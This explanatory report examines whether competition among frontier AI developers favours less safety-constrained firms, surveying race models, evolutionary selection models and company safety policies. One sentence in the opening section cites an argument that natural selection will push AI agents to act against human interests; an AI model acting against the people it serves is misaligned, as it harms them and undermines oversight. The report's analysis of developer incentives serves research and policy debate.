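# Does competition select against safety-constrained AI developers?

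## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They are known as frontier developers, a term that also covers any state programme working near the highest current capability. Many have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve such frameworks. Testing and safeguards take time and money, and a company that delays a release to do more testing or add safeguards may lose customers to a less careful rival.

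People have long suspected that in a hard enough war, revolution or market, the side willing to drop basic constraints has the advantage. The question is whether competition likewise lets the least careful AI developers prevail. Governments have so far left much of the choice about safety constraints to the companies. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that the accord carries no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

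In this report, a safety constraint is a limit that a competitor sets on its own conduct to avoid harm, and keeps even when breaking it would help the competitor win. Shelving a dangerous product because nobody would buy it doesn't count, since that is an ordinary business decision.

### Two opposed claims

In its strong form, the claim is that cautious developers lose. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), companies that follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risk being out-competed, so a developer that holds back gives an advantage to a less scrupulous one. (Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has extended the idea from the companies to their products, arguing that natural selection will push AI agents to act against human interests.)

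The rival claim is that safety helps a developer win. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the economic reasons. Customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for the safe one, and a company that releases something dangerous may lose its reputation and face lawsuits and regulation. The three researchers doubted that these incentives were strong enough in AI, but thought they were the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. Some developers go further and hope for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a careful leader.

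Experts are split. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, collected comments that include the prediction that market forces will push firms to release models they privately expect to do great harm. The comments also include the prediction that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident, and the backlash that would follow.

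### Selection, adaptation and selective entry

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also argues that competitive pressure will probably push even companies that want to take more care to go along with the others. Such a company survives by changing its behaviour, which is a different process from going out of business and leaves different evidence.

Selection is a change in who remains or leads that happens because competitors with some trait lose, fail or disappear. The economist Armen Alchian applied the idea to business in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which treated the economy as a mechanism that picks among firms, much as nature picks among organisms. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, summarise the argument as being that firms cannot really calculate their way to the highest profit, but the market "adopts"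 those that happen to fit it best. This can happen without any firm changing course or understanding the process.

Adaptation occurs when the same competitors change their behaviour because the contest rewards different conduct. It was the usual explanation of how organisations change when the sociologists Hannan and Freeman offered selection as an alternative in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*. They argued that inertia makes selection important. If organisations find it very hard to change their structure, then change across an industry has to come largely from some organisations disappearing and others replacing them.

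There is also selective entry, where those who join a contest differ from those who stay out. If careful people decide not to join a race, the entrants will be less careful than average before any competition takes place.

These are hard to tell apart from the result alone. Suppose five companies, Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Fir, can build frontier models. The managers of Ash, Birch and Cedar believe in testing each new model for twelve weeks before release, while those of Elm and Fir settle for two. Some years later, every company still releasing frontier models tests for two weeks. Any of the following histories could have led to this result.

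| | Selection | Adaptation | Selective entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch and Cedar | Kept testing for twelve weeks, lost customers and closed | Cut testing to two weeks and stayed in business | Never built a frontier model |
| Companies in the contest, start and end | 5, then 2 | 5, then 5 | 2, then 2 |
| Their average testing time, start and end | 8 weeks, then 2 | 8 weeks, then 2 | 2 weeks throughout |
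| Evidence to look for | Failures and takeovers, mostly among the cautious | Dated changes of policy inside surviving companies | Founders, staff and investors who declined to take part |

Closure is the extreme case. Ash might survive as a small firm while Elm takes the lead, and that would still be selection.

Giving money to struggling cautious companies would help under selection. It would do little under adaptation, where Ash's managers would happily go back to twelve weeks if a rule made every other company do the same. Under selective entry, persuading careful people to stay out of the industry leaves it with less careful leaders.

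Real histories will mix selection and adaptation, but simple arithmetic can sometimes separate the two. If Ash closes while Birch and Cedar each cut their testing from 12 weeks to 7, average testing time falls from 8 weeks among the original five developers to 4.5 among the four survivors. Ash's closure alone would have lowered the average to 7, so selection accounts for 1 week of the fall and adaptation for the other 2.5.

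The two processes are also linked, because the fear of being replaced leads groups to adapt. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that when one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others eventually either adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. His main example is Japan, which in his account gave up firearms for roughly two hundred years under the Tokugawa shoguns. American steamships arrived in 1853, and after fifteen years of upheaval the country began learning everything it could from the West. This counts as adaptation because the same country remained but changed its conduct. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had probably allowed Japan to hold out for so long, and that a people on the open steppe would have felt the pressure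 much sooner.

Dafoe also borrowed the idea of "vicarious selection" from the history of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a whole plane to see whether it crashes. Managers can similarly imagine what would happen to a company that kept a safety constraint, and drop the constraint before any company has failed. An absence of failures may therefore mean that caution puts companies at little disadvantage, or that they have all abandoned it already.

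### Why the constraint has to cost something

A safety constraint is binding when it puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, such as by delaying a release, using up money or losing a contract. Suppose a developer called Ash promises never to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If none of its models comes close to having that ability, Ash can keep the promise without giving anything up, so its later success or bankruptcy would not show how caution affects a developer's chances. The promise becomes a test when Ash has to hold back a finished product while a competitor, Elm, sells a similar one.

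GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, explaining that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen, a statement that remains in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The pledge had therefore never made Anthropic pause while its rivals continued, so the company's commercial success under it is no evidence that a developer can pause and remain competitive. The policy change is better evidence, but of adaptation rather than selection, and Anthropic was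 adapting to a situation it expected, not one that had happened.

Other constraints have taken at least some staff and computing power. In 2025, several developers added stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold. Whether these safeguards took enough resources to affect any developer's competitive position is a separate question.

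Some of what people call safety doesn't constrain developers. A coding assistant that never deletes its user's files is both safer and easier to sell, so Elm would build it as readily as Ash. Dafoe has suggested treating safety, for this purpose, as whatever is left after removing the parts that improve performance. The strong claim requires this remainder to be large, whereas the rival claim is in effect that it is small.

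Even when a constraint is binding, a company may fail or loosen the constraint for other reasons. Ash may have failed because it raised less money than Elm, and Birch may have shortened its tests because the last ten weeks of testing had never found anything. The strongest evidence would come from competitors with similar resources in the same contest, where one kept a burdensome constraint and another did not, or from a company that dropped a constraint soon after a rival's move and cited the rival as its reason.

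### Competitive pressure as a slope

Dafoe (2020) argued in *AI Governance* that a developer in a winner-take-all race has a strong incentive to cut corners. When he discussed the essay with readers, he offered "competitive pressure" as a more precise term than "intense competition". Competitive pressure is the slope $\partial p/\partial x$, where $p$ is a competitor's chance of winning and $x$ is its own investment in winning, with everyone else's investment held fixed. In a pure lottery, extra investment doesn't improve the odds, so competitive pressure is zero however large the prize.

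The slope depends heavily on how close the race is. Suppose one developer is $d$ months ahead of its only rival, and luck still plays some part, so that its chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve such as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/2}}$$

The 2 is arbitrary and sets how much luck matters. When the two developers are level, $p$ is 50 percent, and one that saves a month by skipping some tests raises it to 62 percent. A developer already twelve months ahead has about a 99.8 percent chance, and the same shortcut adds only a tenth of a percentage point, so the developer would be taking a risk for almost no gain. A developer twelve months behind would gain less than two tenths of a point.

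Dafoe expected rising pressure to make some competitors drop out because they cannot keep up, and to make those who remain put more into winning and less into everything else they value. Selection and adaptation can thus have the same cause, and the slope alone is not enough to predict which will dominate.

### Seven conditions

Competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the result. The following conditions, most of which Askell and colleagues discuss in some form, affect how strongly competition pushes developers to cut back on safety or what a developer loses by doing so.

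1. The share of the prize that goes to the first. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, a few months of testing cost little. Being first in AI could pay because the leader locks in customers and buys up scarce chips, data and researchers. But a follower can copy the leader's research and wait for regulation to become clearer, and Askell and colleagues concede that these advantages may turn out to be the larger ones.

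2. The advantage gained by breaking the constraint. In Gan's model, which describes an illustrative scenario, a company that halves the share of its computing power going to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because its stock of chips keeps growing. On the invented curve above, though, falling that far behind a level rival would cut its chance of winning from 50 to about 11 percent.

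3. Whether the harm is private or shared. Private harm falls on the competitor that caused it, through lost sales or a lawsuit, say, and gives that competitor a reason to be careful. Shared harm falls on all competitors or on the public. Gan's model has a catastrophe at any one company wiping out the stakes of all, yet each company weighs only its own part of the loss. Private harm weakens the effect without abolishing it. Dafoe's comparison is with an auction in which every bidder pays: people will still burn their own resources to win a prize.

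4. Whether others can see the breach and punish it. Rivals who meet repeatedly can retaliate, and customers can leave, but only if they know what happened. Outsiders find it hard to judge how safe a complex model is, and companies may not agree on what counts as breaking a promise. The American nuclear industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, and Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator stands behind it and can impose sanctions.

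5. The size of the lead, meaning how far the front-runner is ahead of the next competitor. A long lead leaves room for caution at the front. What it does to those behind is less certain. Participants who fell behind in the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) leaned more towards the unsafe option. In a model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the state that is behind leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or that the rivals are only moderately hostile.

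6. The number of competitors. A model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* has each firm moving resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. Gan reaches a similar result when the danger from the industry as a whole does not depend on how many companies are in it. If each new company brings its own fixed danger instead, individual companies may slow down as others join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

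7. How far winning depends on willing supporters. An AI company needs engineers who could work elsewhere, and customers and investors who could take their money to a rival. Employees at technology companies have already shown that they care what their products do to other people. Where such people can leave, and mind enough about a broken constraint to do so, breaking it costs the company some of what it needs to win. A competitor that can compel its supporters, or do without them, has less to lose.

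## Game theory: why developers who care about safety may still race

Game theorists model contests like this one by assuming that each player chooses how to act knowing that the others are doing the same. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, so developers who would all prefer a slow and careful race can end up in a fast one without any of them being reckless or mistaken.

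### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind that later researchers have often returned to.

1. Each team has a capability, $c$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a ceiling, $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds AI first, so every precaution costs a team some of its chance of winning.
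4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds. The number $e$, or enmity, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The ceiling $\mu$ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When $\mu$ is 10, teams usually differ so much in capability that dropping every precaution would not change the winner. When it is 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins.

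Suppose two companies, Ash and Elm, are racing with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, there is no risk of disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If Elm then lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 59.5 percent, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54 despite the new risk of disaster. Ash has the same reason to lower its safety level, and once it does, Elm has a reason to lower its own again.

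The companies stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. A further small cut, $\varepsilon$, would raise a company's chance of winning by about $\varepsilon$, and a win is now worth only 0.5, so the gain is $0.5\varepsilon$. The cut would also add $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the half of races the company would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $0.5\varepsilon$ and cancels the gain. The race now ends in disaster half the time, and each company's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both were completely safe.

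With $n$ teams, the equilibrium safety level is $\mu/(en)$, or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Enmity greatly affects how much safety teams choose. If Ash and Elm each thought the other's success half as good as their own, both would choose complete safety in this example.

### Knowing where the rivals stand

Suppose instead that both companies know both capabilities, and that Ash is 0.3 ahead. If Ash chose a safety level of 0.4, Elm could overtake it by setting its own just below 0.1. At enmity 1 Elm would do so, because it prefers a small chance of success to certain defeat. Ash therefore chooses 0.3, where Elm could only draw level even if it took no precautions. The more capable company still wins, but 70 percent of such races end in disaster. Two equally capable companies would take no precautions.

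Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might deal out, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster at enmity 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, $\mu = 1$ | Two teams, $\mu = 2$ | Five teams, $\mu = 1$ | Five teams, $\mu = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every case in the table, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With enmity at 0.5 and $\mu$ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

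The model's more surprising result is that disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. It is less clear whether teams that know their own capability should also know their rivals'. At enmity 0.5 and $\mu = 1$, two teams have a disaster 42 percent of the time when each knows both capabilities, compared with 56 percent when each knows only its own.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) traced part of this to the rule that the highest score always wins. They added luck using the same S-shaped curve that illustrated competitive pressure earlier. A state whose net score is $k$ higher than its rival's wins with probability $1/(1+\exp(-mk))$, where $m$ measures how decisive the race is. At $m = 0$ the race is a lottery and both states choose complete safety. As $m$ grows without limit, the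 model approaches the original one. Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer if the two states discover that they are far apart, or more dangerous if they discover that they are close. The safety benefit is larger than the added danger unless the race is very decisive. In the paper's illustration, this reverses at $m = 6$, where a state with a net score 0.1 higher than its rival's has about a 65 percent chance of winning.

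The missile race of the late 1950s is one example. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4 such missiles, while it had 40.

The original model is also optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. If the loser's choices counted for as much as the winner's in the Ash and Elm example, each company would bear the full competitive disadvantage of its precautions but get only half the benefit. Their safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and three races in four would end in disaster.

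### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms may race even when they expect winning to do them more harm than good. In their model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. As the number of competitors grows, firms move faster and less safely. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

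To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, that a catastrophe costs every firm 30, and that anyone's AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Building it is then worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 30 = -2$ on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, the firm already faces an expected loss of 9. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, its expected loss falls to 5.5. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

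The calculation depends on the harm being shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the general point that shared harm does not affect the comparison between going first and letting a rival go first, whereas private harm does.

Some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it, which is not necessarily hypocritical. Bueno de Mesquita argued that a firm caught in an AI race could sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because they would relieve the pressure on it to keep up. That doesn't show that any particular company is sincere, since rules can also protect established companies from new ones.

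In this model, limiting firms' computing power or money does not reliably make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but with few competitors it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI less safe.

### Whether one company's caution slows the others

The same three researchers found that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to caution, as long as its rivals believe the commitment. The rivals then slow down too, and every firm may end up better off.

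This also works in the race between Ash and Elm. Suppose Ash binds itself to complete safety, in the version where neither knows its own or the other's capability. Elm's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, up from 0.5, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to stay competitive. The probability of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. Ash now wins only one race in three, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because none of its wins now end in disaster, whereas half did before. The promise has to be binding, because once Elm was relying on it, Ash could raise its payoff to 0.43 by secretly lowering its safety level to about 0.7.

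Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one company. When one of several evenly matched competitors slows slightly, the others become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages them to slow down, but with three or more companies, each further month of speed can also become more valuable to them. Which effect is larger depends on the ratio between the prize for leading and what every surviving company keeps anyway. With three companies, the rivals slow down if the ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in being first, so it makes sense that rivals in their model respond to caution with caution. In Gan's main case the ratio is exactly three, and a small slowdown by one company has no effect on the others. A larger one makes them slow down somewhat, but achieves much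 less than a rule for every company would.

### Pacing instead of racing

In the original two-team model, companies choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) allows for such responses. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to "pace the frontier".

The model has two firms, each choosing a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its accumulated progress, and the capability frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate $g$. This rate is less than 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier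 is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

Two firms that are both at the threshold can race, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Racing increases capability faster than pacing by $1 - g$. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. A firm that slows down alone gives up a larger amount of profit growth, $(1-g)\alpha$. These two amounts are the boundaries between three ranges of hazard. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, they are 0.5 and 1.

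- Below 0.5, the firms race. Both do better that way than by pacing, so there is no agreement for them to keep.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own if the other is set on racing.
- Above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing still is. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

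Even in the low range, a small lasting hazard eventually produces a disaster if the firms race forever. The firms accept this because they discount the distant future. They also count only their own lost profits. If they cared about harm to the public as well, pacing would be easier to sustain.

In the middle range, the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If both then pace, the leader benefits from having slowed down. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, because it gave up its lead for only a short period of safety. When the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would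 itself be dangerous.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger leads to more caution, while in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* the threat of a shared catastrophe does not restrain developers. The models differ in whether a developer can lower the danger by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh's leader sets the frontier by itself, so the hazard stops growing and starts to fall as soon as the leader pauses. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead regardless cannot lower the danger this way.

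### Seeing what the rival is doing

Pacing gets harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that see each other's models only when they are released to the public, after a fixed delay. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Firms can keep pacing whatever the delay in the high range of hazards, only if the delay is short enough in the middle range, and not at all in the low range. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their unreleased models.

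Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had found that transparency can also do harm. In its model, the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when both firms stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would be behind for too long before its rival followed.

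In the numerical example, disaster strikes a continuing race after 1 unit of time on average. A firm does better to keep racing only if news that it has stopped would take more than 15 units to reach its rival. Firms that stop together earn more than eight times as much as firms that race, so even a few percent chance that the rival hears before a disaster is enough to justify stopping.

The result changes if each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. Faster news of a rival's decision to stop then has two opposing effects. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a reasonable rival will soon follow, but it also reduces the loss from carrying on until there is proof that the rival has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time, the two can still agree to stop together. If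 it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, each would rather wait for proof, so both race. If it arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse by shortening the delay from more than 2.3 units to the range where both firms race.

These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn who is ahead, then each makes one choice and can't respond to what the others chose. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is keeping its word, and can punish it or follow its example. By this logic, publishing how far ahead a company is could have the opposite effect from letting inspectors check whether it has slowed down.

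### When competition delays a release

Competition doesn't always make firms release AI systems sooner. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled two firms deciding whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. A release shows everyone whether the system is safe, whereas private testing is imperfect. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. The firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

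The last feature can cause a race to the bottom, in which both firms release earlier than they would if they were maximising their joint profits. The risk grows as the two systems become more alike, because similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. A head start is worth most when the rival's system also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no competitor to stay ahead of. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to.

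But when firms' systems are similar, each firm can also learn from the other's mistakes, so each may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the firms go from releasing too early, to waiting for each other and releasing too late, to not releasing now, which they would also choose if they coordinated. Choi and colleagues measure "too early" and "too late" against the firms' joint profits, so the waiting may be good for everyone else when the harm to society is large.

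This result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm, which is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice. In the models where a disaster ends everything, nobody is left to benefit from the rival's experiment, so the reason to let the rival go first disappears.

### How large the effect could be

Most of these papers show which way competition pushes but not how far. Gan quantified the effect for a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each stage.

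| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

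The race leads to a different outcome from the common rule for two reasons. Arriving a year early multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, and each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Neither factor alone produces much of a race. Without the reward for speed, the risk falls to 12 percent. If each company had to count all of its own danger but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent.

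In the model, raising every company's required safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 percent. The risk would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing harder. Gan therefore expects the audits in the White House accord to reduce risk without slowing anyone down.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then worked out how strong the competition would have to be to make them do it. The calculation therefore shows how much companies could gain from a common rule if they raced this hard, but not whether they do. It also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47 percent.

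### Adaptation without selection

Most of these models follow a fixed set of players deciding how safe to be. They can explain adaptation, in which a careful company becomes less careful, but they explain little about which companies survive. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for example, the firm that falls behind earns lower profits but never closes.

In the original two-team race, competition makes both companies less safe, but it doesn't favour the less careful one. When Ash and Elm each know only their own capability, each picks a safety level equal to half of it. The more capable company wins, and it is also the safer of the two.

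That holds because the two companies want the same things and reason the same way. A company with a real safety constraint is different, as when Ash committed itself to complete safety. Elm became more careful, the world became safer and Ash's expected payoff rose, but Ash lost two times out of three. The model covers only one race. If losing left Ash with less money and computing power for the next one, a few defeats could eliminate it and leave Elm competing with a less careful company. Evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out, are better suited to studying that possibility.

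## Theory of selection: when the unconstrained competitor survives

Suppose that Ash finishes its safety work before it releases a model and Elm skips it. Luck matters too, so each company's result in a race follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Skipping safety adds 0.5 to Elm's average result. The gap between the two results then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and Elm wins with probability

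$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

Ash still wins more than one race in three, but even a modest disadvantage compounds when losing companies close. Suppose half the companies in a large industry behave like Ash and half like Elm. In each round they compete in pairs, the loser closes, and a new company with the winner's policy replaces it. Companies like Elm make up 57 percent of the industry after one round, 81 percent after five and 95 percent after ten, even though no company changes its policy.

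Accidents can reverse Elm's advantage. If skipping safety gives Elm a probability $q$ of an accident that disqualifies it and makes Ash the winner, Elm wins with probability $0.64(1-q)$. With a 10 percent chance of an accident, Elm still wins 57 percent of the time. Its advantage disappears at about 22 percent, and above that selection favors careful companies. The accident helps Ash only if it happens before Ash has closed.

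An accident that ruins both companies never helps Ash. At the same 22 percent accident rate, Elm wins half the races, Ash wins 28 percent, and 22 percent have no winner. Elm would win just as often by being careful, since two careful companies would each win half. But it still wins 64 percent of the races that leave a survivor. Such accidents could favour caution only if there were many separate industries, some made up entirely of careful companies. Those industries would outlast the others, but frontier AI is a single industry.

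### Gambling for first place

Skipping safety may not improve a company's average result. A developer that omits small trial runs might save months or have to start again. Suppose skipping safety leaves Elm's average the same as everyone else's but doubles its standard deviation to 2. Against one careful rival, Elm gains nothing, because its unusually bad results are as common as its unusually good ones. In a larger field, Elm gains an advantage, because only a very good result wins and finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

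| Companies in the race, all careful except Elm | Elm's chance of winning | An equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 31% | 20% |
| 10 | 24% | 10% |

In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) found that whether winner-take-all contests leave only risk-takers depends on how many compete and how. Economists had long suspected that such contests, including patent races, would have this effect. Dekel and Scotchmer wanted to know whether evolution had made males fond of risk. Their main model randomly divides a very large population into groups of equal size. Each member takes the gamble it inherited a taste for, and the member with the highest result produces the group's entire next generation.

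One of their examples compares a certain result of 1 with a gamble that also averages 1, paying 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. In pairs, the certain result wins two times out of three, and the gamblers die out. In groups of five or more, the gamblers take over, because even a lone gambler wins a third of the time, which is more than an equal share of wins. Pairs don't always produce a clear winner. A gamble that pays 1.5 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise also averages 1. It usually beats the certain result but loses to the first gamble five times in nine, so the three options form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

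Dekel and Scotchmer say that one option "tail dominates" another if, for every result above some high level, it is at least as likely to exceed that result, and for some it is more likely. An option that tail dominates all the others takes over once the groups are large enough, however bad its lower results are.

The effect is weaker when the whole population competes in one contest with one winner. Dekel and Scotchmer compare an option that is equally likely to yield 1 or 2 with one that is equally likely to yield 0 or 2. The better option takes over when there are many small contests. In one very large contest, somebody nearly always gets 2, so the low results rarely affect who wins, and the option the next generation inherits is a matter of luck. A riskier option reliably takes over in such a contest if it can produce higher results than the safer one ever can. Frontier AI is one contest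 with a handful of competitors, so the middle rows of the table are probably a better guide than either extreme.

### Policies that spread by imitation

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built an evolutionary model of an AI race that takes a number of development rounds. In each round, a safe company pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, $s$. The companies share a small benefit from their current products in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe company may have an accident and lose everything it has earned, with probability $p$ if it is unsafe throughout. In each round, others may also discover that it is unsafe, in which case it earns nothing that round.

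A hundred companies race each other in pairs. Each company is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. From time to time, a company compares its earnings with those of another and may adopt the other's policy. The probability that it does so depends on the difference in earnings, following the same S-shaped curve that earlier related the lead in a race to the chance of winning.

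Imitation of this kind is adaptation, but the equations would be the same under selection, where unsuccessful companies close and newcomers copy the successful ones. The model can therefore show which policy spreads, but not whether it spreads by adaptation or selection.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Measured per round of work, and taking the prize as 1, two safe companies get $1/2$ each and two unsafe ones get $(1-p)s/2$ each. An unsafe company gets $(1-p)s$ against a safe one, which gets nothing. The companies are therefore better off all being safe than all being unsafe when

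$$p > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

But the safe policy spreads only if it also earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires $1/2 + 0 > (1-p)(s + s/2)$, or

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

If skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges:

| Probability of an accident | Better for the companies as a group | Policy that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
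| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

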